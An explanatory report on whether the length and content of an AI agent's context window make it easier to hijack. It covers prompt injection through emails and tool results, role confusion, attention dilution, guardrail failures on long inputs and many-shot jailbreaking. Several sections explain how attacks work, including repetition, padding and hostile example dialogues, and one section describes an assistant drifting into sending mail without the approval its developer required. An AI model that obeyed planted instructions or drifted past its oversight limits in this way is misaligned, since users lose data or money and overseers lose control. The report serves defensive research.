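# How the Length and Content of the Context Window Affect an AI Agent's Resistance to Manipulation

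## What an agent's context window contains and how text in it can manipulate the agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, calls a tool such as a search engine or a mailbox, reads what the tool returns, and repeats until it has finished. Its context window is everything the model can read at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, the units of text a model reads; Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages and text from strangers, and a stranger who gets words into it may be able to change what the agent does. Developers therefore have reason to ask whether a longer or more cluttered window makes an agent easier to hijack, and whether keeping the window small is a sound safety principle or just a way to keep it tidy.

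### One run of an email assistant

A user might ask an assistant with access to their mailbox to go through the morning's mail and answer anything about a conference in Lisbon. Before that request arrives, the context window already holds several thousand tokens. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions. Next are descriptions of the tools for searching the mail, opening a message and sending a message, so that the model can call them in the right format. Saved memory follows, with notes the agent wrote in earlier sessions, for instance that the user prefers trains to planes.

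The agent then runs in a loop. The model writes a call to the search tool, the application runs the search and appends the results to the window, and the model runs again on the whole, longer sequence. When the model opens a message, the text of that message is added too. The model's own remarks, tool calls and drafts also stay in the window, so they are part of its input at every later step. If the window fills up, many agents use compaction, in which a model summarises the run so far and the summary replaces the original text.

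Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session of the company's coding agent, with illustrative token counts. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything, including a 4,200-token system prompt. The user's first request takes 45 tokens. To carry it out, the agent reads four files, some search results and a test log, which total 8,700 tokens, nearly 200 times as many as the request. An email assistant's context has roughly similar proportions, with other people's messages in place of source files. The estimates below use those proportions for a run that opens twenty emails of ordinary length.

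| Part of the window | Rough size in tokens | Who controls the text |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,000 | The developer |
| Tool descriptions | 100 for names alone, far more in full | The developer, or an outside supplier of the tool |
| Saved memory | 700 | The agent, drawing on whatever it read in earlier sessions |
| User's request | 50 | The user |
| Twenty emails | 8,000 | Whoever sent them |
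| The agent's own calls, remarks and drafts | 2,000 | The model, influenced by everything before |
| Compaction summary, if there is one | About an eighth of what it replaces | The model, influenced by everything it summarises |

By the end of this run, strangers have written more than half of the window. They may also have influenced parts that look safe. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists six places where an attacker's text can enter: retrieved documents, tool results, memory records, tool descriptions, messages from other agents, and installed skills, which are files of reusable instructions that an agent loads when needed. Skills deserve particular care because their purpose is to direct the model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns developers that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models but can also be more sensitive to instructions in skills and similar files.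 It strongly recommends auditing these files.

Compaction and memory make it harder to tell who wrote what. In Anthropic's simulation, compaction replaces about 14,400 tokens of conversation with a single summary of about 1,700, while the system prompt and saved memory reload in full. The summary mixes the user's requests with material from files and tool outputs. If an instruction planted in an email survives compaction, it appears in a summary the model wrote, without the label that marked it as part of someone's email.

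The leading models of late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that figure for all four current Claude models, from Fable 5.2 to the small Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, up to 922,000 of them for input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory. For Google's Gemini 4 models, AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, lists 1,048,576 tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words. The same models can have much smaller windows in consumer apps. A Gemini user without a paid plan, for example, gets 32,000 tokens. Cost also discourages filling the window, since OpenAI charges double for input once a GPT-6.2 Astra request passes 272,000 input tokens, according to TrustList.

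Agent runs vary in length much more than context windows do. Anthropic's simulated session covers two small programming tasks and a commit, and reaches about 22,000 tokens before compaction. Anthropic also describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused "across millions of tokens in long-running tasks". No current window holds that much, so such a run has to rely on compaction, notes saved outside the window, or subagents, which are helper agents with their own windows. In the simulated session, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. This keeps the main agent's window short, but the result depends on text the main agent never saw.

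### One sequence, partly labelled

Older software can keep commands separate from data. For example, a database can accept a query through one channel and the user's input through another, and it will never execute the input. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) points out that this separation solved SQL injection, the database attack that prompt injection is named after, and that language models have no equivalent. A model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, weighting each through an operation called attention. Instructions from the developer and instructions in a stranger's email enter this computation in the same form, as tokens.

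Developers make up for this with role labels, special markers in the sequence that show where each message begins and who sent it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, distinguishes five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the maker of the application, user messages from the end user, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs such as a mail search. The application sets the role, and the model cannot change it. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Assistant and tool messages have no authority, so the model should treat a command inside an email as information unless someone with authority has told it to act on such commands.

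In practice, that exception covers many requests. A user may ask an assistant to do what Alice requested in her email, and Weng and colleagues observe that an agent that treats the email purely as data then has nothing to do. In their other example, a user asks the agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The agent has to take the amount and the account from the bill, so an attacker who tampers with the bill can add a second payment labeled as a service charge. An agent that ignored every email would avoid this attack but couldn't complete either task.

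The labels are also weaker than the written rules suggest. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that sounding like a user affected how models internally represented the source of a text more than its label did. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which label surrounded a given token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then relabelled the users' words in 200 real conversations as tool output. In four models, the classifier still assigned these words to the user with an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, and to the tool with no more than 20 percent.

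Agents obey injected instructions more often when this confusion is stronger. In 1,000 trials, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages containing the same instruction to send out a private file, but varied the text around it. The agent complied 2 percent of the time when the instruction registered least as user text, and 70 percent when it registered most. The models in the labelling experiment had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish the roles better. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a correct label is enough for a model to identify who is speaking.

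### Who the attacker is

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, the email assistant's user might want it to write convincing fraud letters. Ignoring the user is not a workable defense, because the model is supposed to follow the user's requests.

In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, an email or a tool result for an agent to read, and the user is usually the victim. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the term in September 2022. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that came to light in June 2025, allowed one crafted email to extract data without any click from the recipient, according to Rijo. Some writers, including Rijo, also speak of "direct" prompt injection when users type the attack themselves. Calling most of those cases jailbreaks instead makes it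 clear who the attacker is.

Gradual drift is harder to attribute to anyone. Over a long conversation, an agent moves away from its instructions in steps, none of which looks like an attack. Suppose the developer has told the email assistant to show every draft to the user before sending. The user approves thirty drafts, grows impatient, and lets one routine reply go out unseen, then another. Ten replies later, the window contains a record of the assistant sending mail without asking, and the model may continue to do so. A user can cause this deliberately, and so can a correspondent over a series of emails. It can also happen without an attacker, when the agent's own earlier output serves as the precedent. OpenAI says the model should not let lower-ranking content, including its own previous messages, influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. Those previous messages may not be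 genuine, since developers can insert assistant messages that the model never produced.

Evidence about one of these forms may not apply to another. A long window might weaken a model's refusals without changing how it handles planted instructions, or the reverse.

### Length, content and position

When an agent misbehaves late in a long run, the length of the run may not be the cause, because three things have usually changed together. The context window contains more text, its content is different and includes more text from strangers, and the developer's instructions are thousands of tokens back, while the latest email is right next to the point where the model writes its next word.

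An agent can be hijacked more often in long runs even if the length of its context window has no effect on the model, because it reads more attacks. Suppose one email in a hundred contains a planted instruction, and the agent obeys 4 percent of the planted instructions it reads, however long the window is. A run that opens three emails then has a 0.12 percent chance of being hijacked, and a run that opens sixty has a 2.4 percent chance, about twenty times as high. Someone comparing these runs in the agent's logs could wrongly conclude that a longer window makes the model easier to manipulate.

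Experiments can partly separate the effects of content, position and length. To test content, a researcher swaps one passage for another of equal length in the same place. To test position, the researcher moves a passage and leaves everything else unchanged. Length is harder to isolate. The usual method is to add padding, harmless text whose only purpose is to make the window longer, but this also moves the passage being tested further from the start of the window, the end, or both. Researchers who report an effect of length should therefore state where they put the padding, and preferably try more than one place.

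Ye and colleagues found that the further a token was from the start of a long system prompt, the less the models internally registered it as system text. Inserting extra system labels made no difference. An instruction on the tenth page of a system prompt may therefore carry less weight than one on the first, even before any outside text enters the context window.

The right defense depends on whether an agent is easier to manipulate because of the context window's length, its content, or the position of text within it. If length is the cause, cutting even harmless text makes the agent safer. If hostile content is the cause, cutting text helps only if it removes that content, and a 500-token window containing a well-made attack is still dangerous. If position is the cause, a developer could repeat the key instructions near the end of the window without shortening it.

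### Attack success, refusal and plain failure

Most experiments in this field report either an attack success rate or a refusal rate. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The refusal rate is usually the share of harmful requests that the model declines, but Weng and colleagues use the term for the share of harmless tasks in which a defence blocks at least one action, so a lower rate is better in their results.

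The two rates need not add up to 100 percent, because a model may neither comply nor refuse. When asked for something harmful at the end of a very long window, it may lose track of the request, answer a different question or produce nonsense. A hijacked email assistant also needs some competence to do harm, since it has to find the planted instruction, call the right tool and copy the attacker's address correctly. A model that handles long windows badly will fail at these steps as well as at the user's work, which lowers its attack success rate and makes it look safer if that rate is the only measure.

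Suppose an agent completes 90 percent of ordinary tasks in a short window and falls for 20 percent of attacks. In a very long window, it completes 30 percent of tasks and falls for 8 percent of attacks. The attack success rate has dropped by more than half, but the task completion rate has dropped by two thirds, so the agent has become slightly easier to manipulate relative to what it can still do. A more capable model with the same weakness would be more dangerous at that length.

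One safeguard is to run harmless tasks at the same context length and report both results. Weng and colleagues combine the two in a single score by multiplying the share of attacks that fail by the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. With their own defence, 3.8 percent of attacks succeed and the agent completes 87.5 percent of ordinary tasks, which gives a score of 0.84. An agent that does nothing scores zero, even though no attack on it succeeds. Readers still need the separate figures to see which one caused a change in the score. For jailbreaks, the refusal rate helps distinguish resistance from failure. If attack success falls with length and refusals rise, the model may be resisting, but if refusals stay flat or fall too, it is probably just failing. Even a rise in refusals needs a check against harmless requests, because a model that has lost track of its task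 may start to refuse those too.

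## Attention dilution in theory and in measurements inside models

The attention weights that a model gives to the earlier tokens in its context window always sum to one, so the average token gets less weight as the window grows. Attention dilution is the fall in the weight given to one passage as more text is added. It could explain failures in long windows if the developer's instructions lose so much weight that the model stops following them. However, the same arithmetic applies equally to an attacker's instructions.

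### How softmax divides attention

The weighing takes place in attention heads, small units arranged in layers, of which a model has hundreds or thousands. Each head scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

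Suppose one token matters to a head and scores d points more than the other n − 1 tokens, which all score the same. Only differences between scores affect the weights, so the others can count as zero, and each of them then adds e^0, or 1, to the sum. The weight of the token that matters is

e^d / (e^d + n − 1).

A token with an advantage of d = 8 contributes e^8, or about 2,981, to the total. In a window of 1,000 tokens, the other tokens contribute 999, so the token gets about 75 percent of the head's attention. In a window of a million tokens, it gets 0.3 percent. Rearranging the formula gives the advantage a token needs to keep a weight w in a window of n tokens: d = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

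| Tokens in the window | Weight of a token that scores 8 points higher | Advantage needed for a weight of 75 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 3% | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14.9 |

The required advantage grows slowly, with the logarithm of the length, rising 2.3 points for every tenfold increase. A window a thousand times longer needs less than twice the advantage. But a head that learned to give a token 8 points will not necessarily give it 15 when the text gets longer.

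Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that a standard model with a fixed vocabulary can produce attention scores only within a fixed range, however long the text. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, no token's weight in a window of n tokens can exceed e^δ / n, so every head that attends to the whole window must lose focus once the window is long enough.

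That length depends on δ and may be very large. When the researchers fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to two of Google's Gemma models, the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. A difference of 5.7 limits any single token to about 7 percent of the attention in that file, and to 0.03 percent in a window of a million tokens. But the sharpest head in the smaller model had a difference of 14.8, which would allow one token 72 percent of the attention in a million-token window. The maximum in the larger model was 32.7, enough to make dilution negligible at any length now in use. These attention figures are upper limits, since they assume that every other token gets the head's lowest score. Still, the theorem does not rule out a few sharp heads working across a whole modern window.

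Heads can lose focus long before they reach the limit. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one head to find the largest item in lists of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6 percent of the time on lists of 16, 70.1 percent on lists of 512, and 12.4 percent on lists of 16,384. The head had learned to give the largest item a score advantage that was only big enough for its training lists. Training on long sequences can encourage larger advantages, but the researchers showed that these require larger internal weights, which make the model more likely to overfit and give the wrong item the top score.

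Attention scaling changes the softmax instead. Some designs multiply every score by ln n. In the worked example, this turns e^d into n^d, so the token's weight approaches 100 percent as the window grows if d is greater than 1. Veličković and colleagues tried a different correction, which sharpens a head's scores when its attention is too spread out. It raised accuracy from 70.1 to 72.5 percent on lists of 512 items, and from 12.4 to 14.0 percent on lists of 16,384. They call the method ad hoc and think designs that rely less on softmax deserve more research. Some of these designs limit a head to nearby text, and others drop the requirement that the weights sum to one.

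### Why padding weakens both sides

Suppose the window holds two instructions, one from the developer with a score of 8 and one from a stranger with a score of 7. Each instruction's attention weight is e raised to its score, divided by the same sum over all tokens. That sum cancels in the ratio of the two weights, which is e^(8 − 7), or about 2.7, regardless of the number of tokens. In a window of 1,000 tokens where all the others score 0, the developer's instruction gets 59 percent of the attention and the stranger's gets 22 percent. In a window of a million tokens, they get 0.30 and 0.11 percent.

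Harmless padding therefore dilutes a hostile instruction as much as a trusted one. If the model follows whichever instruction gets more attention, padding doesn't change which one it follows. If an instruction needs a minimum amount of attention to have any effect, enough padding could make the model follow neither, and the agent would fail at its task without being any easier to hijack. Dilution helps an attacker only if some other factor affects the two instructions differently.

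Position can change the ratio of attention between the developer's instruction and a stranger's, because a long run leaves the system prompt far behind the newest tool result. If the distance lowers the developer's score by two points and leaves the stranger's unchanged, the ratio goes from 2.7 to 1 in the developer's favour to 2.7 to 1 against. Padding placed between the two instructions would have this effect, but the same padding in front of both would leave the distance between them unchanged. Ye and colleagues found that system text registers less as system text further into a long prompt, which is one sign that models treat positions differently.

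Repetition also makes the weights unequal. Each copy of an instruction adds a term to the sum, so k copies have the same total weight as one copy with a score ln k higher. Three copies of the stranger's instruction would outweigh the developer's single one. An attacker who fills a fixed share of the window with copies avoids dilution however long the window gets. A developer can likewise give important instructions more weight by repeating them.

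Many-shot jailbreaking is a form of repetition that fills the window with example exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, measured attention in Llama-3.1-8B as it processed a prompt with 32 such examples. The share of attention that each example gave to earlier ones rose with the number of examples and levelled off at about 24. They suggest that this may explain why more examples help the attacker, and why adding more eventually stops helping. The curve is weak evidence for this explanation because a model that spread its attention evenly over all earlier text would produce a similar one. In such a model, the second example would give about 69 percent of its attention to the first, and the twenty-fourth would give about 98 percent to those before it, because there is more earlier text. The examples may also work as evidence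 about how the conversation will probably continue, in which case their content would matter more than the total attention they get.

Training is the remaining source of asymmetry, and the one developers control most directly. It determines how a head scores each kind of text and what the model does with the information. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, a rule known as the instruction hierarchy. If most of that training used short windows, the advantage it gave trusted text might not carry over to long ones. Attention scaling, which multiplies all scores by ln n, also multiplies the difference between two instructions' scores, so the higher-scoring instruction gains attention relative to the other as the window grows. This helps the developer only if the developer's instruction already scores higher before scaling.

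### Dilution in guardrail models

The most detailed measurements of dilution come from guardrail models, separate models that label inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short passages, some harmful and some not, in harmless filler from English Wikipedia and varied the total length from 256 to about 32,000 words. They tested 15 guardrails of 4 to 20 billion parameters, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately.

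Recall, the share of unsafe passages that a guardrail labels unsafe, fell from 76.0 percent at the shortest length to 25.1 percent at the longest. For safe passages, the share labelled correctly fell by an average of only 1.3 points. Most of the guardrails had therefore shifted towards labelling everything safe rather than become erratic.

Individual models varied widely around the averages. Recall fell from 86.4 to 0.1 percent for WildGuard-7B and from 83.7 to 68.9 percent for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B. NemotronGuardV2 performed worst at 4,000 words and partly recovered by 32,000, so longer text was not always harder. Some errors were formatting failures rather than misjudgements. At the longest setting, nearly 40 percent of WildGuard's outputs did not follow the required format, and the researchers counted these as wrong.

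Filler makes a text longer and also reduces the share of it that is unsafe. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the whole text. Recall fell from 85.4 to 67.5 percent, a loss of about 18 points, compared with 51 points with filler. This suggests that dilution accounts for roughly two thirds of the loss and length for the rest. The split is approximate because repetition also gives the guardrail more chances to catch the unsafe passage. But length alone cannot explain the difference between the two losses, because the texts were equally long.

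The kind of filler also mattered. In a smaller test with six guardrails, recall fell by 41 points with chat conversations as filler, 35 points with program code and 33 points with Chinese text. In the main experiment, guardrails did slightly better when the filler was on the same topic as the hidden passage, by 1.7 to 4.5 points depending on the length. The researchers think related text keeps the model's attention on the risky subject.

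Position had a larger effect, which grew with length. Guardrails caught unsafe prompts more often when these appeared at the start or end of the text than in the middle. The gap was 6.7 points at 256 words and 30.9 points at 16,000, though at 32,000 words the end position lost much of its advantage. If agents show the same pattern, the system prompt at the start of the window and the newest tool result at the end are both in favourable positions, while the user's request may be in the less favourable middle.

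Chen and colleagues then measured how much attention the last input token, from which the model produces its label, gave to the unsafe passage in six of the guardrails. Averaged over all heads and layers, the passage's share of attention was 3.0 to 5.1 times smaller at 32,000 words than at 256. The text had grown 128-fold, so the share fell far less than it would have if the models spread attention evenly. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the text, attention to unsafe material was higher at the longest length than at the shortest.

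The models' preference for the label "unsafe" over "safe" weakened as attention fell. Because attention, preference and recall all fall with length, they could be correlated without influencing one another. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the effect of length. These were 0.65 between attention and the preference for "unsafe", 0.83 between that preference and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. The calculation used 48 averages, one for each model at each of eight lengths, but averages from the same model are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than 48 independent points would provide. Chen and colleagues describe the correlations as consistent with a causal chain but do not claim that they prove one.

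The researchers obtained more direct evidence by hiding parts of the input. On texts of about 8,000 to 32,000 words, the six guardrails caught 47.8 percent of unsafe passages when they could read the whole input. When they could read only the unsafe passage and the fixed wording of the prompt template, recall rose to 70.2 percent. When the researchers hid the unsafe passage and kept an equal amount of random filler, recall fell to 24.0 percent. The guardrails could not see anything harmful in that case, so the 24 percent is better understood as a false-alarm rate. The comparison still shows that shortening the text helped only when the unsafe passage remained.

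In each guardrail, Chen and colleagues also selected the 5 percent of heads that most consistently attended more to unsafe passages than to filler. Most of these heads already did so in the general-purpose models from which developers had built the guardrails, and safety training had strengthened them. Multiplying their attention to the unsafe passage by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Weak attention in the selected heads therefore contributes to the failures, but restoring it recovers much less recall than removing the filler does.

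The two remedies in *LongGuard* follow from these findings, and neither requires retraining. Chunking splits a long text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each one and flags the whole text if any piece looks unsafe. Head sharpening divides the scores in the selected heads by a number below one, which widens the differences between them. In the worked example, dividing by 0.5 would double the advantage from 8 points to 16 and raise the weight at a million tokens from 0.3 to 90 percent. The system uses a lookup table to choose the setting for each guardrail and text length, and applies the remedy only to texts the guardrail has first classified as safe.

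| Six guardrails, average over all lengths | No remedy | Chunking | Head sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score for unsafe text, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Safe texts wrongly flagged | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Tokens processed at 32,000 words, relative to one ordinary check | 1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Chunking catches more harmful text but raises more false alarms, because the guardrail can make a mistake on each piece. In a separate test without the lookup table, guardrails flagged 75 percent of safe texts when 32,000 words were divided into 512 pieces, and 35 percent when they were divided into 64. A developer who cannot see inside a guardrail has to use chunking, since head sharpening requires access to the model's attention.

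These results do not carry over directly to agents, because guardrails are classifiers. A guardrail has to detect hostile text, so it fails when dilution hides that text. Padding can therefore weaken the guardrail that protects an agent while making the agent less likely to act on the injection, since an agent does not follow an instruction it misses.

Jailbreaks are closer to the guardrail's case, since a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, studied this in Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They located a pattern of internal activity that controls refusal. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11 to 91 percent, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94 to 1 percent. They then gave the model a harmless puzzle along with a request and varied the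 length of its reasoning about the puzzle from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. Longer reasoning weakened the refusal pattern in the later layers when the request was harmful, but made little difference when it was harmless.

As the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the model's attention also shifted from the harmful part of the prompt to the puzzle part. Dilution alone cannot explain this shift. Both parts stayed the same length, so the ratio of attention between them could change only if their attention scores changed. The scores may have changed because the puzzle was more relevant to what the model had just been writing. The content of the context window therefore seems to have mattered here as well as its length.

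### How attention moves to an injected instruction

A prompt injection places hostile instructions in the same context window as trusted ones, and researchers can measure which get more attention. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured this in five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was an instruction, such as to correct a text's grammar, followed by the text, which sometimes contained an injected instruction. Just before the model began its answer, certain attention heads gave much of their attention to the original instruction if the text was ordinary, but shifted it to the injected instruction if the text contained an attack. The types of attack that succeeded most often also drew the most attention away from the original instruction.

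The researchers built a detector that adds up the attention to the original instruction in the heads that show this shift most clearly. In Llama 3, these were about 0.3 percent of all heads. They measured the detector's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on two sets of short inputs.

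Length had little effect on the selected heads. When Hung and colleagues kept the instruction the same and lengthened the text after it, attention to the instruction fell far more slowly than the text grew. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a head with a large enough score advantage can keep its focus while the average head loses it. It also suggests that, at least in short inputs, a hostile sentence redirects more attention than a larger amount of harmless text.

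The pattern is less clear in agents. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the same detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and banking tasks and encounter instructions planted in tool results. The average AUROC fell to 0.57, barely better than chance. In Qwen2-1.5B, the one model they examined head by head, the share of attention on the user's instruction rose instead of falling in about 42 percent of heads when an attack was present.

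The attacks could still be detected. When Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier on AgentDojo and let it use heads whose attention moved in either direction, the AUROC rose to 0.94. The test covered only 51 samples. AgentDojo's tool results also differ from the short inputs in both structure and length, so the original detector's failure cannot be attributed to length alone. The failure does mean that a shift of attention away from the user's instruction is not a universal sign of a hijack.

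### Experiments that change a model's attention

Attention might move to an injected instruction because the model is already going to obey it, or for some unrelated reason. To find out whether attention helps cause the hijack, researchers have to change it and see whether the agent acts differently. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3.5-27B on 90 AgentDojo attacks, of which 28 had succeeded, 30 partly succeeded and 32 failed. Successful attacks drew more attention in layers 31 to 47, and blocking all attention to the injected text in those layers reversed 9 of the 28 hijacks. Blocking it in earlier layers reversed 4, and blocking it in later layers reversed 3. With so few cases, these differences could be partly due to chance.

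The researchers also raised and lowered the scores of the injected text by fixed amounts, and larger adjustments changed more outcomes. Subtracting 5 points reversed 6 of the 28 successful hijacks, and subtracting 10 reversed 10. Adding 10 points made 15 of the 32 failed attacks succeed. This is good evidence that attention to hostile text in these layers contributes to hijacking.

But attention has to change a great deal to have this effect. Lowering an injected token's attention score by ten points cuts its odds against the rest of the window by a factor of about 22,000, and a reduction of that size still left 18 of the 28 hijacks in place. Lengthening a window from 1,000 to a million tokens can reduce a token's weight by a factor of 1,000 at most, and it also reduces the weight of the user's request. The remaining hijacks probably depended on other layers, or on information that had already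 passed from the injected text to other tokens.

A model's internal activity can also encode where an instruction came from without this affecting the model's behaviour. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, trained a simple classifier to tell from the internal activity of Qwen-2.5-7B whether a command was an instruction to carry out or part of a text to be summarised. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.92 even when they reversed the formatting cues present in its training data. They then edited the activity along the direction that separates the two roles, in a task where the model chose between a weather tool and a calculator. Edits at layers up to 16 never changed the choice, although the role was already readable there. Edits at layers 18 to 22 changed it in 82 to 98 percent of cases.

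In a test on AgentDojo attacks, Yu and colleagues replaced the model's entire internal state at one position just before it acted. When they inserted a state from a hijacked run at layer 20, the agent carried out the attack in 65.4 percent of the runs in which it had originally resisted, compared with 5.6 percent when they inserted a random direction. Inserting a state from a resisting run into hijacked runs lowered the attack's success rate to 15.2 percent. These swaps show where the outcome can still change but not which information decides it, because a whole state contains much more than the source of an instruction. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a similar result for models that break their system prompts. States from runs that resisted changed the outcome much more often than random noise of the same size.

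Yu and colleagues found that in longer Qwen runs, editing a single position in the later layers did less to stop attacks, while editing the whole injected passage or repeating the edit still worked. By that stage, the hostile text's influence may have spread across many positions, which would also make it hard to measure using attention from one token.

An attention weight shows how much a head draws on a token, but not what information it takes or what later layers do with it. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment that altered the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model so that it carried a wrong name. The heads that normally copy names from the text still attended to the correct name at least as strongly as before, but they passed on the wrong one. Attention weights alone would have suggested that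 the model was using the correct name.

Small attention weights can also matter. In the same research, only 6 to 8 percent of the attention to an unaltered prompt's true topic came from the last few positions before the answer, but in the 7-billion-parameter model that small share carried most of the topic's effect on the answer. A system prompt may therefore still govern what the model does after its share of attention has fallen from 75 to 3 percent, and an injected sentence with a similarly small share may still hijack the model.

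All these attention measurements come from models with public weights, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Outside researchers normally cannot measure attention inside Claude, GPT or Gemini models, so they have to infer how a long context window affects those models from their behavior.

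## Experiments with hundreds of example dialogues

In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker places many invented example exchanges, called shots, before the real request. Adding more shots usually makes the model more likely to comply. Each shot adds both length and hostile content, however, and researchers disagree about which of the two causes this increase.

### The original experiments

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) wrote the examples for *Many-shot Jailbreaking* with the help of a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse. They shuffled hundreds of harmful questions and answers, formatted them as a conversation between a user and the target model, and sent it as one query ending with the question they wanted answered. The basic attack requires API access because chat products such as ChatGPT do not let users insert an invented conversation history.

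The researchers tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. Some prompts asked for help with harmful acts, such as building weapons or spreading disinformation. Others were yes-or-no questions about personality traits such as psychopathy, or ordinary questions that a jailbroken model would answer with an insult. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed completely with 5 example dialogues and worked consistently with 256. The success rate on requests for help with harmful acts was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for all five models to adopt the harmful answers. *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that harmful replies from Claude 2.0 become more likely only beyond a certain number of examples.

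The choice of examples mattered too. When the final request involved deception, examples from the discrimination category alone did not work. Examples from every category except deception worked about as well as the standard attack. The attacker therefore needs varied examples, but they don't have to include the exact harm the attacker is after.

### A power law for harmful replies

An attack's success rate is not very informative when a model almost always refuses, because a hundred attempts will probably all fail whether the true chance of success is one in a thousand or one in a million. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful reply. They reported the negative log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of that probability with the sign reversed. Lower values mean a more effective attack. A probability of 37 percent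 gives a value of 1, and 0.005 percent gives about 10.

Averaged over many requests, this value followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

average negative log-likelihood = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor that it approaches but never crosses. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line with a downward slope of α on a graph with logarithmic axes. If C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is zero, the value is 10 with one example, 1 with 100 and 0.5 with 400. Every fourfold increase in examples halves it. A floor of 2.3 would keep the typical probability of the harmful reply below 10 percent however many examples the attacker added.

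The researchers found similar curves on six sets of questions unrelated to safety, including trivia and commonsense reasoning. They suggest that the attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Consistent with this explanation, larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to learn faster from examples and needed fewer of them before they complied.

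The law describes the probability of a given reply, not the attack's success rate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both in Llama-3.1-8B in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. The negative log-likelihood fell steadily as they added examples, but the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. They also note that negative log-likelihood tends to fall as any context gets longer, because more text generally makes the next words easier to predict, so a smooth curve can make an attack look more effective than it is.

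### Why training moved the curve without flattening it

To find out how safety training affects the power law, Anil and colleagues tracked C and α during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores given to its own replies. Both methods raised C, which made harmful replies less likely at the start, but neither reduced α, so additional examples kept weakening the model's resistance at the same rate.

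The researchers then trained models directly against the attack. They trained one model on harmless replies to attacks of up to ten examples and tested it on attacks of up to 30. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning on similar attacks. In both cases, C rose again and α barely changed.

A likely reason is that C and α depend on different properties of the model. C depends on how unlikely the model is to give a harmful reply before it has seen any examples, which refusal training changes directly. α depends on how quickly the model learns from examples, an ability it also needs for harmless work. The researchers suspect that the model uses the same internal mechanisms to learn from harmful and harmless examples. If so, it may be hard to remove the weakness without making the model worse at learning from its prompt.

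The difference affects how many more examples an attacker needs. In the worked example, 200 examples bring the typical probability of a harmful reply to 49 percent. If training doubled C, the attacker would need 800 examples to reach the same probability. If it halved α instead, they would need 40,000. Raising C may be enough for a model with a short window, but a longer window gives the attacker room for the extra examples. The attacker can also lower C again by combining the examples with another kind of jailbreak.

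### Examples as evidence

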